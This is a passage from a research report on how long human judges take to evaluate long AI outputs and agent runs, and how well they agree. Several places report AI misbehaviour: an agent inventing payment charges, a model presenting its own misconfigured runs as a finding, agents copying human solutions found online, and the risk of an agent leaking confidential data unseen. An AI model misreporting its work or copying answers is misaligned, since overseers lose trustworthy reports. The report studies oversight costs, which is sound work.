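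### Marking clauses and comparing translations

A judge can also read the whole source and then assess the output piece by piece. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied this method in *LONGEVAL* for summaries of at least 150 words. They first surveyed 162 papers on such summaries and found that 119 had no human evaluation. Twenty papers described human evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because the texts were long. Of the 44 papers that used human judges, only 12 reported how well the judges agreed, which helps explain why there is so little evidence on how length relates to disagreement.

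Krishna and colleagues then had three people judge whether each of 120 summaries was faithful to its source, either a science fiction story or a biomedical article. Some judges gave the whole summary one score. Others marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the researchers averaged the marks. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between judges was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for the averaged marks. Part of this improvement comes from averaging, since errors on single clauses tend to cancel when a score combines twenty of them. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order.

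When annotators checked summaries of the stories, they took a median of 41 seconds to mark each clause. At about ten words a clause, a typical summary of 227 words would take roughly 15 minutes. The median for the first five clauses of each summary was 116 seconds, which again suggests that getting to know the text takes a fixed amount of time. Even this figure probably understates that time. The stories average about 5,200 words, which take over 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If an annotator reads the whole story before marking the first clause, only that clause is slow, and it has little effect on the median.

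Two attempts to save time had mixed results. When annotators marked only half of the clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the full one (rank correlation 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between judges grew by 30 to 40%. Highlighting relevant sentences in the source cut the time for the first clauses from 116 seconds to 85. Over all clauses, however, annotators with automatic highlights were slightly slower, and their accuracy was about the same. Most of the annotators questioned said they still had to read the entire source.

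The work also required skilled people. In a qualification test with planted errors, where guessing would give 50%, online crowd workers selected for their good records were right 62% of the time. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right about 90% of the time. The freelancers earned $15 to $16.50 an hour, so the pay rate w was still modest, but the cheapest judges were already unsuitable for this longer text.

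Krishna and colleagues collected ratings, not comparisons. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested both on the same material in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators worked in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but can handle more than two judges.

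| | Chinese to English | English to German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | baseline |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | about 20% more |
| Choosing the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 | about 60% less |

A simple choice between two translations requires reading both, so it took about 80% as long as marking the errors in a single translation. Agreement was slightly higher than for separate marking, but all of these values are low, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

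Marking errors side by side was slower but made the translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same error, translators marked it in the same place in both translations 27% of the time if they saw them separately, and 68% of the time if they saw them together. A judge who reads two long agent runs on different days could easily penalize the same flaw in only one of them.

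Song and colleagues also divided the texts into three groups by length. When translators saw two translations side by side, they agreed most on the shortest texts. The researchers suggest that longer texts force people to weigh more things at once. This is direct evidence that length can increase disagreement, even among texts that averaged only 32 words in one language pair and 72 in the other. However, the groups differed in more than length. A longer text gives each system more chances to make errors, so the judge is more likely to have to choose between two translations with different faults.

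### Skipped endings and a preference for length

Treating comparison time as linear in length assumes that people read everything. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, checked this by blurring the text and revealing only the words under the reader's mouse pointer. They removed the longest tenth of the material, then collected three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies. The prompt and both replies together averaged 356 words.

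Readers rarely skipped the beginning of a reply but often skipped words near the end, especially in the reply they rejected. They seem to have decided partway through. This saves time, and in this study people who agreed had not read a larger share of the text than people who disagreed. But the replies were short. A judge who stops reading an agent's report early may miss test results or an admission that something failed at the end of it.

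The study also found that pairs of annotators who disagreed had read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for pairs who agreed, probably because people slow down when a choice is difficult. These per-word times don't measure the effect of longer texts. Going back and forth between the two replies was also more common among annotators who disagreed, while rereading in general was more common among those who agreed.

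People can also prefer an output because it is longer. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their best model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. When they fitted a statistical model to predict each verdict from the summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, the predicted figure for summaries of equal length was about 65%. The effect was larger for news articles. An article's first three sentences, copied as a summary, scored 6.23 out of 7, while the reference summaries, which were a third shorter, scored 5.54. At equal length, the predicted gap was 0.14 points instead of 0.69.

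Preferring a longer summary can be reasonable, because it can cover more, but a reward model may exaggerate this preference. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to choose between the old and new versions. People preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. For the smaller of the two main reward models, the figures were 87% and 64%. A model trained with such rewards learns to write longer text, as theirs did, so the next round of comparisons takes longer to read.

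Presentation influences experts' choices too. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Surface features explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than those two scores did. These features included length but also ratings of clarity and completeness, which are real virtues, so the result doesn't isolate a preference for length. It does show that an expert can choose the better-presented answer even when their own scores don't indicate that it is safer.

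### Length, difficulty and disagreement

The table below puts the main timings and agreement rates together. A dash means that the researchers did not report a figure.

| | What the judge takes in | Time per comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A Reddit post and two short summaries | – | 72% |
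| Wu and colleagues, passages | About 450 words and two or three summaries | 1.8–4 minutes | – |
| Nakano and colleagues | Two answers with references | 10 minutes | 73% |
| Wu and colleagues, books | A whole book and many summaries | Over 12 hours of reading, shared by all verdicts | Nearly 80% |

Judging time grows with the amount to read, and a fixed amount of time plus a roughly linear increase fits all of the timings. Agreement was at least as high after 12 hours of reading as after a couple of minutes, so length alone does not seem to make people disagree.

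Two results point the other way. Song and colleagues found that translators agreed most on the shortest texts, and Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed only 67% of the time on summaries of news articles, which are longer than Reddit posts. Each comparison was made within a single study, so both deserve some weight, but neither study held the difficulty of the pairs constant. Difficulty clearly matters, since in Stiennon and colleagues' study the gap in agreement between hard and easy pairs was about three times as large as the gap between news articles and Reddit posts.

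The figures for books are reassuring only about the length of the source. The labelers read a long book but compared summaries short enough to see on one screen, so in the cost identity c was very large and r was small. Two people who have read the same book share a basis for judging a page of text about it. With two long agent runs, r is also large, and each judge may notice different parts of what the agents did.

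## What annotators record when they judge agent runs

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how long people take to judge agent runs using figures for SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. An experienced engineer needs about an hour to complete one of its tasks. Annotators for TRAIL, a 2025 dataset of agents' errors, took about two hours to mark up a single run on such a task, so the review ratio is about 2. Comparing two runs with the same care could take nearly four hours.

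Five datasets from 2026 contain judgments by people who studied agent runs, but in only one did annotators choose the better of two runs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had two annotators make that choice for 291 pairs. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, also used comparisons, but their experts compared two ways of evaluating an agent, each consisting of a written plan and the code that carried it out. The agent's runs were only background material.

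The other three datasets record what went wrong in a single run. Pisupati and colleagues had data scientists check errors that an AI model had flagged. For *LongRCA Bench*, students traced each failure to a step and one of the agents involved. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had researchers audit the failed runs of agents that operate a desktop computer.

| | Average run | Judges | Question | Judging time | Agreement |
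|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 11 turns | 2 annotators | Which of two runs is better? | – | Kappa 0.71–0.86 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 145 events | 3 engineers | Which of two evaluations is better on each of five criteria? | 68 minutes per pair | Kappa 0.92 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | – | 3 data scientists | Is each flagged step an error, and is the explanation right? | 20 minutes (customer service), 30 minutes (data analysis) | Alpha 0.78 |
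| *LongRCA Bench* | 156 steps | 22 computer science students | Which role and which step caused the failure? | 30–40 minutes | 66% on the role, 40% on the step |
| Hu and colleagues | 60 steps | 10 graduate researchers | Where does the run fall short of the rubric, and which step was decisive? | – | Kappa 0.77–0.88 |

Turns, events and steps are different units, and two datasets that both count steps may divide a run differently, so the lengths in the table are only a rough guide.

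### Judging time and reading time

The students who worked on *LongRCA Bench* typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run, which is too little to read most of the records in full. More than half of the runs came from TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips. The middle third of these runs by length are 130,000 to 186,000 characters long, and each would take 87 to 124 minutes to read at six characters per word and 250 words a minute. At the same speed, each programming run in the middle third by length would take 3.6 to 5.7 hours.

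The students were instructed to review the complete record. To help them navigate it, an AI model summarized the agents' actions without giving an opinion on the cause of the failure. The students had to support each answer with the original text, but they must have skimmed or skipped much of the rest. Skimming keeps judging time from growing in proportion to the record's length, but two judges who skim may read different parts, which may explain some of their disagreement.

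Pisupati and colleagues saved time by having data scientists check possible errors that an AI judge had already flagged and explained. For each flagged step, the data scientists decided whether the judge was right, had found a real error but explained it badly, or should not have flagged the step. They reviewed only runs with at least one flag, because otherwise they would have had to search for errors themselves. Their 20 to 30 minutes therefore cover only the time spent checking the judge's findings, and errors the judge missed could go unnoticed.

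Their timings also show that the number of steps is a poor predictor of how long a run takes to judge. The data-analysis runs took 50% longer to judge than the customer-service runs, although they typically had fewer steps and fewer flags (about three flags per run, compared with five). Each step contained more text, and the annotators had to follow code instead of a conversation with a customer.

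The timings from Zhou and colleagues match the identity t = c + 2r most closely. Their instructions suggested 15 to 20 minutes to study the agent and its runs (c), then 20 to 30 minutes for each of the two evaluations (r). The midpoints, 17.5 and 25 minutes, give 67.5 minutes per comparison, and the measured average was 68. The match is so close that the experts may simply have kept to the suggested times, in which case the average is weak evidence of how long the work needed.

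The experts may have needed more than 25 minutes. One of the two evaluations came from a general coding assistant, and in a sample of 20 such evaluations, the plan averaged 584 lines and the code 1,902. To read both in 25 minutes, an expert would have to cover about 100 lines a minute, which is much too fast to check code carefully.

Even at this pace, the three experts needed a total of 136 hours to judge 40 cases each, not counting a two-hour training session per expert. At $60 an hour, the rate in the bug-fix example, one verdict would cost $68 and three verdicts on the same pair would cost $204.

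### How the choice of pairs raises agreement

The pairs in Wang and colleagues' dataset come closest to the comparisons that RLHF needs. Both runs in a pair start from the same request and have the same tools, and annotators choose the better one. The dataset has four kinds of task. The lengths below are averages over all 1,171 pairs, while the kappas come from the 291 that people judged. The token counts include the tool descriptions.

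| Kind of task | Turns | Tokens per run | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 8.3 | 1,700 | 0.86 |
| Requests that the tools can't help with | 2.2 | 1,400 | 0.81 |
| Recovering from errors | 15.4 | 4,500 | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 12.4 | 3,500 | 0.71 |

Length may partly explain why agreement was lower on the two kinds of task with longer runs, but the lowest kappa was not for the longest runs, and the annotators also had to answer different questions. To judge a refusal, they looked mainly for the worst moment in the run, such as a tool call that helped the user do harm. To judge a plan, they had to weigh missing subtasks, wrong tool settings and needless repetition against each other, and two equally careful readers can weigh these faults differently.

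If annotators choose each side half the time, a kappa of 0.71 corresponds to 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.86 to 93%. Labelers who compared short Reddit summaries agreed 72% of the time. Agent runs are unlikely to be so much easier to compare, and the way the researchers chose the pairs probably explains much of the difference.

The researchers first had a panel of AI judges score every run from 1 to 5. If the scores were far apart or the judges disagreed about a serious fault, the run went through another AI review, and the researchers discarded it if it remained unclear. They then paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones. Finally, an AI judge compared the two runs in each pair directly, and the pair stayed in the dataset only if this judge also chose the higher-scoring run. People saw only the pairs that remained after these checks.

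Such filtering can raise measured agreement substantially even though the judges are no better. Suppose that 40% of pairs are clear and people agree on 95% of them, but on only 60% of the unclear ones. Overall agreement is then 74%, for a kappa of 0.48 if each side wins half the time. If a filter removes half of the unclear pairs, agreement rises to 80% and kappa to 0.60. If it removes all of them, agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.90.

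Wang and colleagues tried to avoid easy choices by including pairs whose scores differed by only one point and by matching many runs in length and style. But about 30% of the runs contain deliberate changes, such as a dropped budget limit or a claim to have used a tool that the agent never called. An annotator who spots such a fault has a clear reason to reject the run, but has no such reason when two runs both do a decent job in different ways. A developer comparing two strong agents would see many pairs like that.

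The runs are also short compared with most agent work. A run of 4,500 tokens takes about 14 minutes to read, while the median record for a coding agent is eight times as long. In one published example, a user asks for help with a hospital's computer systems over many turns, then asks for a script to bypass a security check. The two runs are identical up to that request, so the judge only has to compare what comes after it. In the cost identity, the shared conversation adds to c, and r is small. Two agents that worked independently for a day would share little or nothing, so the judge would have to read nearly all of both records.

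Selection probably raised agreement in Zhou and colleagues' study too. Every pair included their own system, and the experts preferred it in 79.5% of their judgments. In the sample of 20, its code averaged 289 lines, less than a sixth the length of the coding assistant's. The experts had instructions to favor shorter code if it did the same job. In many cases, they could probably tell from the number of files which side would win.

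### Why annotators choose different steps

*LongRCA Bench* reports lower human agreement. Its failures arose in ordinary runs, without planted faults, and its agreement figures are from before experts resolved disagreements and removed ambiguous cases. The students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. In half of the runs, this step came 48 or more steps before the end.

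Two students named the same step in 40% of cases and steps within five of each other in another 10%. In 38%, their steps were more than 20 apart. So when they disagreed, they usually had different explanations of the failure and weren't just choosing between neighboring steps.

The students often blamed different agents. The agents in these runs work in teams, with roles such as planning the task, carrying it out and checking the result. Students who blamed the same role chose the same step 59% of the time, compared with 4% for those who blamed different roles.

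One run shows how several answers can seem reasonable. A user wanted a three-day trip for no more than $1,200. The agent in charge of lodging found an apartment for $317 a night but recorded that as the total for both nights. It made the same mistake with four other properties in the same batch of records (steps 73 to 77). Another agent checked the budget and approved it. A third later fixed an unrelated arithmetic error but not the lodging price. At the correct price, flights and lodging alone would cost $1,230.

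The reference answer is step 73, where the batch begins, although the apartment that the agents chose appears at step 74. The annotation rules exclude blaming the agent that approved the budget, because its check only missed an error that already existed. A student could still make a good argument for blaming that agent, since a competent check would have saved the trip. A student who gave that answer, after forgetting the rule or weighing the evidence differently, would be more than ten steps away from the reference answer.

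Other datasets define the step differently. According to *LongRCA Bench*, TraceElephant labels the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Another, Failure as a Process, has separate labels for the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign of trouble. MP-Bench accepts several plausible steps for the same failure. If a failure can have more than one cause, a low rate of exact agreement doesn't necessarily mean that annotators made mistakes.

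The raw figures also exaggerate how much easier it is to agree on the role. A run has at most seven roles, and some are at fault far more often than others. If two students guessed according to these frequencies, they would agree on the role about 30% of the time, assuming that the runs with several annotations have the same mix of tasks as the full dataset. They would hardly ever guess the same step. Corrected for chance agreement, kappa is about 0.5 for the role and 0.4 for the step, a much smaller difference than the one between 66% and 40%.

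Practice seems to have improved agreement. In a first round on 100 runs, the same group of students agreed on the role 54% of the time and on the step 25% of the time. The researchers then refined how students searched the records and noted their evidence, but kept the same definition of a root cause. In the main round, agreement on the step was about 16 percentage points higher. The runs in the first round may have been harder, so practice may not explain the whole gain.

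All these figures pool runs of very different lengths, with a median of 51 steps for one source of tasks and 257.5 for another. Automated methods for finding the step did worse in every group of longer runs than in the shortest group, but the groups also contained different tasks. The low agreement among students could likewise come from the length of the runs, the difficulty of the tasks or the question itself.

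### Checking the result as well as the record

Hu and colleagues report much better agreement on runs that averaged 60 steps. The researchers who audited the runs agreed up to 98.6% of the time, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.88. That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because most of the verdicts were the same. Whichever kappa goes with the 98.6%, the auditors would have agreed at least 88% of the time by chance. Still, even the lowest kappa is well above any the students achieved.

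The auditors had the more concrete task of checking each run against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent had saved the right figures to a file. A question about the final state of a file has a definite answer, however many steps the agent took. The auditors also recorded the step that caused the failure, but it is less clear how well they agreed on that.

The researchers also had more evidence than the students, who could only reason about what the log contained. Besides the record of the run, the researchers could look at screenshots and the files and databases the agent had left behind. They could also restore the computer to its starting state, replay the agent's actions and confirm that the error appeared.

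This kind of evidence matters because errors in long runs often go unnoticed when they happen. In one case, an agent reviewing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and invented charges instead. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Each looked plausible on its own, so a judge who read only those two documents would have had no reason to doubt them. Mistakes in reading the screen, planning or deciding when to stop caused about four-fifths of the failures. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them were noticed only at the last step.

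The choice of cases probably raised agreement here too. The researchers used a task only if an agent had failed it in all three attempts, and kept the attempt with the highest score. This excluded tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeds, where success and failure may be harder to tell apart.

### The same material with different questions

None of these agreement figures isolates the effect of length, and agreement has no consistent relationship with length across the studies. *LongRCA Bench* has the longest runs and the lowest agreement, but the experts who spent 68 minutes on each comparison agreed almost perfectly.

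Zhou and colleagues asked three experts about five criteria for the same material, which makes it easier to see how the question affects agreement. The experts agreed in every case about which evaluation measured more relevant things (kappa = 1.00). Kappa was 0.89 for which plan was better and 0.70 for which program followed its plan more faithfully.

The last question is probably harder because nobody can answer it from a general impression. An expert has to find each requirement in a plan that may run to hundreds of lines, then look for the code that implements it. Two experts who check different requirements can reach different verdicts. In one case, the plan called for experts to review the results on a five-point scale, but the code only searched for keywords. Someone who read the plan quickly could easily miss this.

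The effect of a run's length may therefore depend on the question the judge has to answer. A longer record makes little difference if the answer is visible in one place, such as whether a file exists, but more if the judge has to connect details that are hundreds of steps apart, as the students did. On present evidence, changing the question can affect agreement at least as much as making the run longer. The two effects may be hard to separate, though, because long tasks tend to raise more questions that require connecting distant details.

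Fixed criteria also remove a source of disagreement in ordinary comparisons. The labelers who disagreed about the summaries of the wedding-dress post weighed accuracy against coverage differently. The experts in Zhou and colleagues' study instead calculated the overall winner from fixed weights: 30% for the relevance of what an evaluation measured, 25% for the quality of the code and 15% for each of the other criteria. Their agreement shows that they saw the same strengths and weaknesses, but not that they would have made the same choice if asked simply which evaluation they preferred.

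Even so, the paper reports that the experts disagreed about the overall winner in 8 of the 40 cases. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures, which imply that only about 8 of the experts' 600 verdicts on single criteria were dissents. For both to be true, each dissent would have to fall in a different case and change the winner there. The 8 cases may instead be those in which the experts disagreed about at least one criterion.

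## Professionals comparing finished work that took hours or days

Studying an agent's record can take longer than doing the task by hand, so many judges look only at the finished work. The largest set of timed judgments of this kind on long tasks comes from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare work by AI models with work by other professionals.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) uses real tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and industrial engineering. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable from a professional in that occupation. The timings cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks. OpenAI ran seven models three times on each of these 220 tasks, and three experts from the same occupation compared every result with the professional's version, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders saw the request, the reference files and two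 or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choice in writing. The deliverables were unlabeled, but graders could sometimes guess the source because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, and a grader took 109 minutes to judge the results, for a review ratio of 0.27. At the median wage for each occupation, the work cost $361 and the judgment $86. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people this experienced usually earn more than the median. If all 13,860 comparisons had taken 109 minutes each, they would have taken about 25,000 hours in total and cost about $1.2 million at those wages.

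### What the 109 minutes include

The real number of hours was probably smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged only the first time each expert graded a task, when the expert still had to read the request and the files. That first judgment includes all of c in t = c + 2r, while later judgments by the same person include much less of it. The graders also sometimes ranked more than two deliverables at once, and the researchers don't report how many they ranked in the 109 minutes. If understanding a task took 30 of those minutes, reviewing each deliverable took about 40 minutes with two deliverables and about 20 with four.

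The task length is uncertain too. Professionals reported how long their own tasks took and other experts checked those times, whereas software measured the grading time. Patwardhan and colleagues also give a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks and don't explain why it differs from the 404-minute figure. The review ratio falls to 0.19 if the longer figure is used.

Even an exact average would not show how judging time grows with task length. Graders might need 109 minutes whatever the task, or 27% of the task length, or an hour plus 12% of the task length. All three rules fit the averages, but for a task of 100 hours, the longest in the set, they give judging times of 1.8, 27 and 13 hours respectively. A breakdown of grading time by task length would help distinguish them, but the researchers published only the average.

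GDPval also keeps c low by design, because its requests contain all the necessary context. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified. In ordinary work, a judge may first have to find out what the client wanted.

### How often the experts agreed

Agreement between two experts who graded the same result was 71%. Each expert could prefer the model's work, prefer the professional's or call a tie. Matching verdicts counted as full agreement, a tie and a preference as half, and opposite preferences as none. Experts who picked among the three verdicts at random would score 56%.

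Nakano and colleagues used the same half credit for short answers with references, which took about ten minutes to compare, and found 73% agreement. Judging took eleven times as long in GDPval, yet agreement was only two points lower. But the judges also differed, and the GDPval graders' expertise in the occupation may have made up for some of the extra difficulty.

Patwardhan and colleagues don't report agreement by task length, and such a breakdown would be hard to interpret. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The models also won less often on longer tasks, so agreement could rise with task length just because the professional's version was more obviously better.

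In a follow-up, other experts reviewed cases where GPT-5's deliverable had lost to the professional's. In about 23% of their ratings, they disagreed with the original result and judged GPT-5's version better. Their most common rating was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker.

Presentation also affected the graders' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients need a readable slide deck, so the graders weren't necessarily wrong to count presentation. But a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn to reward formatting as well as correct figures.

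OpenAI also built an automated judge, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. The judge ran on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that models favor their own output.

### How judging uses up the time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether a professional saves time by trying a model first. The professional reviews the model's deliverable and, if it isn't good enough, does the task from scratch. The expected time is

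M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's running time, R is the judging time, H is the time the professional needs to do the task, and w is the model's win rate (not hourly pay, as in the cost identity). GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and took about 4.5 minutes per task, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes.

That is 44 minutes less than doing the task unaided. If the professional could tell immediately whether the deliverable was good, the expected time would be 251 minutes, or 153 minutes less than working unaided. Judging the deliverable therefore takes 71% of the time that could have been saved.

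The win rate is now history, since GPT-5 is a 2025 model and much stronger ones have replaced it. The formula still shows how much better models can help if judging time stays the same:

| Win rate | Expected time | Speed compared with working unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 194 minutes | 2.1 times |
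| 100% (hypothetical) | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, but even a model that always won would make the professionals only 3.6 times faster, because they would spend almost all of the remaining time judging its work. By the same formula, trying the model saves time only if its win rate w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is 28% here. Since M is small, this break-even win rate is almost the same as the review ratio. If the ratio rose with task length, a model would have to win more often on long tasks to be worth trying.

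The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that the professional starts over whenever the model fails to win outright. Repairing the work may be quicker. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a review of 15 code changes by an AI agent, for tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. None was ready to use, but the reviewers estimated that fixing one would take 42 minutes, about half as long as the original task took. The formula is also too optimistic, because it leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that a reviewer misses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning that using them in real life could do serious harm.

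### Longer projects with shorter reviews

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and video games. The freelancers who originally did the work took 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as the GDPval tasks took. But evaluators needed only 17.4 minutes to compare two agents' deliverables, less than a sixth of GDPval's judging time, so the review ratio was 0.01.

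Evaluators had a limit of 30 minutes per comparison, which partly explains the low figure. They also had the freelancer's deliverable as a reference and a website that could display dozens of file formats. They examined files only until they felt confident, and many of the agents' deliverables were easy to reject. About 18% had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

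Judging time depends on the quality of the work as well as its length. An evaluator can reject a deliverable after finding one fatal flaw, but must check everything that matters before accepting it. The best agent in the original study completed only 2.5% of projects acceptably, so the evaluators rarely had to do a full check. Better agents would leave fewer obvious flaws, so reviews would take longer. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as deliverables become more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

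When evaluators decided only whether a client would accept one agent's deliverable, they agreed 94.4% of the time and took 11.4 minutes. But they rejected nearly every deliverable, and two people who each accepted 3% of them at random would also agree 94% of the time.

The comparisons between agents are more informative. Evaluators could prefer either deliverable or call them equal. Two evaluators gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and preferred opposite deliverables only 5.9% of the time. In the other 37.2%, one chose a tie and the other had a preference. Counting each of those cases as half an agreement, as GDPval does, gives 75.5% agreement, slightly above GDPval's 71%. But this method raises the agreement score when evaluators often choose ties, so the difference doesn't show that these projects were easier to judge.

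### Code changes and shifting standards

Experts can also disagree because they apply different standards. In a later METR study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 code changes by AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which.

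The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, but on average rated them 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about final details. The setup may have caused some of the disagreement, since the maintainers could not run the usual automatic tests and the projects' standards may have changed over the years. With a sample of 47, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

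Two maintainers who disagree about whether to accept a change might still agree that it is better than another one, because a comparison doesn't require a pass mark. METR did not ask for comparisons, so this is a guess. The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Those times could give a ratio of review time to writing time, but the published results don't include an average review time.

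A judge's standard can also shift during a single evening. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports from a three-day AI safety competition. The organizers suggested 20 to 30 minutes per report, which Schipper found about right. Schipper read seven of the reports in one evening, and a script later showed that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level as the evening went on. This is one person's account. METR looked for similar drift among its maintainers, who saw several solutions to the same problem over successive rounds, and found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient. Comparing two deliverables side by side limits the effect of drift because the judge applies the same standard to both.

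The table collects the figures. A dash means that the source gives no usable number.

| | Task length | Judging time | Review ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, ranking deliverables | 6.7 hours | 109 minutes | 0.27 | 71%, with half credit for ties |
| Mazeika and colleagues, comparing two agents | 28.9 hours | 17.4 minutes (limit 30) | 0.01 | 57% identical verdicts |
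| Mazeika and colleagues, accepting or rejecting | 28.9 hours | 11.4 minutes (limit 20) | 0.007 | 94% |
| *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* | – | – | – | 68% of accepted changes accepted again |
| Schipper | Three-day competition | 20–30 minutes | – | – |

In the table, judging times get shorter as the work gets longer. This is better explained by how much time the researchers allowed, and by agent failures that affected how much of it the judges needed, than by longer work being quicker to judge.

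### Grading by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, grades models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Each task has a rubric listing the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of criteria its work meets, and 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. Hong and colleagues note that this approach takes more work than most benchmarks, but they don't report how long grading takes.

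In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Their scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later test met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the index.

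A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of ordinary professional work. One likely reason is that benchmarks favor tasks with easily checked answers, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended work.

Rubric scores still need careful interpretation because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Hong and colleagues give the example of models that suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into workable experiments. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects but gave them up because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. They asked evaluators for an overall verdict instead, which was also quicker.

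### What finished work can hide

All of these judges based their verdicts mainly on the deliverable. A careful judge can find some faults there. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader could catch this mistake by checking the settings, but might be impressed if they read only the conclusions.

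Other faults leave no mark on the deliverable. When METR checked its agent's runs, it excluded several in which the agent had come across the human solution online, because the projects were open source. A judge who saw only the code would have had no reason to suspect this, and might have praised the code for resembling an expert's. An agent could also send confidential data to an outside website while producing an excellent report.

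Spending longer on the report would not help a judge learn how the agent worked, because the report doesn't contain that evidence. Training on such verdicts has the same problem, since a reward model that sees only the final files must give identical files the same score, even if one agent worked honestly and the other copied the answer. If copying tends to produce better files, training will encourage it.

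The remedy is to read at least some of the records, but annotation times for programming runs suggest that reading both runs in a pair would take about four times the task length. Suppose a developer runs GDPval-style comparisons at a review ratio of 0.27 and also has someone read both records for one pair in ten. If the programming figure holds for other work, these audits would raise the average ratio by 0.4, to 0.67, and would take more time than judging all the deliverables.

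## Code review and how detection changes with the size of the change

Reading agents' records takes so long that it matters how much a judge can skip before verdicts become unreliable. Studies of agent work rarely measure this, but software engineering has decades of data on a similar task, code review, in which programmers check a colleague's change for faults before it goes into the shared code. Researchers have recorded how many lines reviewers read, how long they took and how many faults they found.

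### From finding faults to choosing correctly

A code reviewer judges one change and doesn't compare two, so the results need converting. Suppose two agents did a task equally well, except that one left a serious hidden fault. A judge finds the fault with probability d and then prefers the other run. A judge who misses it sees no difference and has to guess, so the judge's accuracy is

d + (1 − d) / 2 = (1 + d) / 2.

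If d is 0.6, the judge picks the better run 80% of the time. If d is 0.3, accuracy falls to 65%. This looks like a modest decline, but the information in each verdict falls by three quarters:

| Chance of finding the fault | Judge accuracy | Bits per verdict if the judge must choose | Bits per verdict if the judge can call a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
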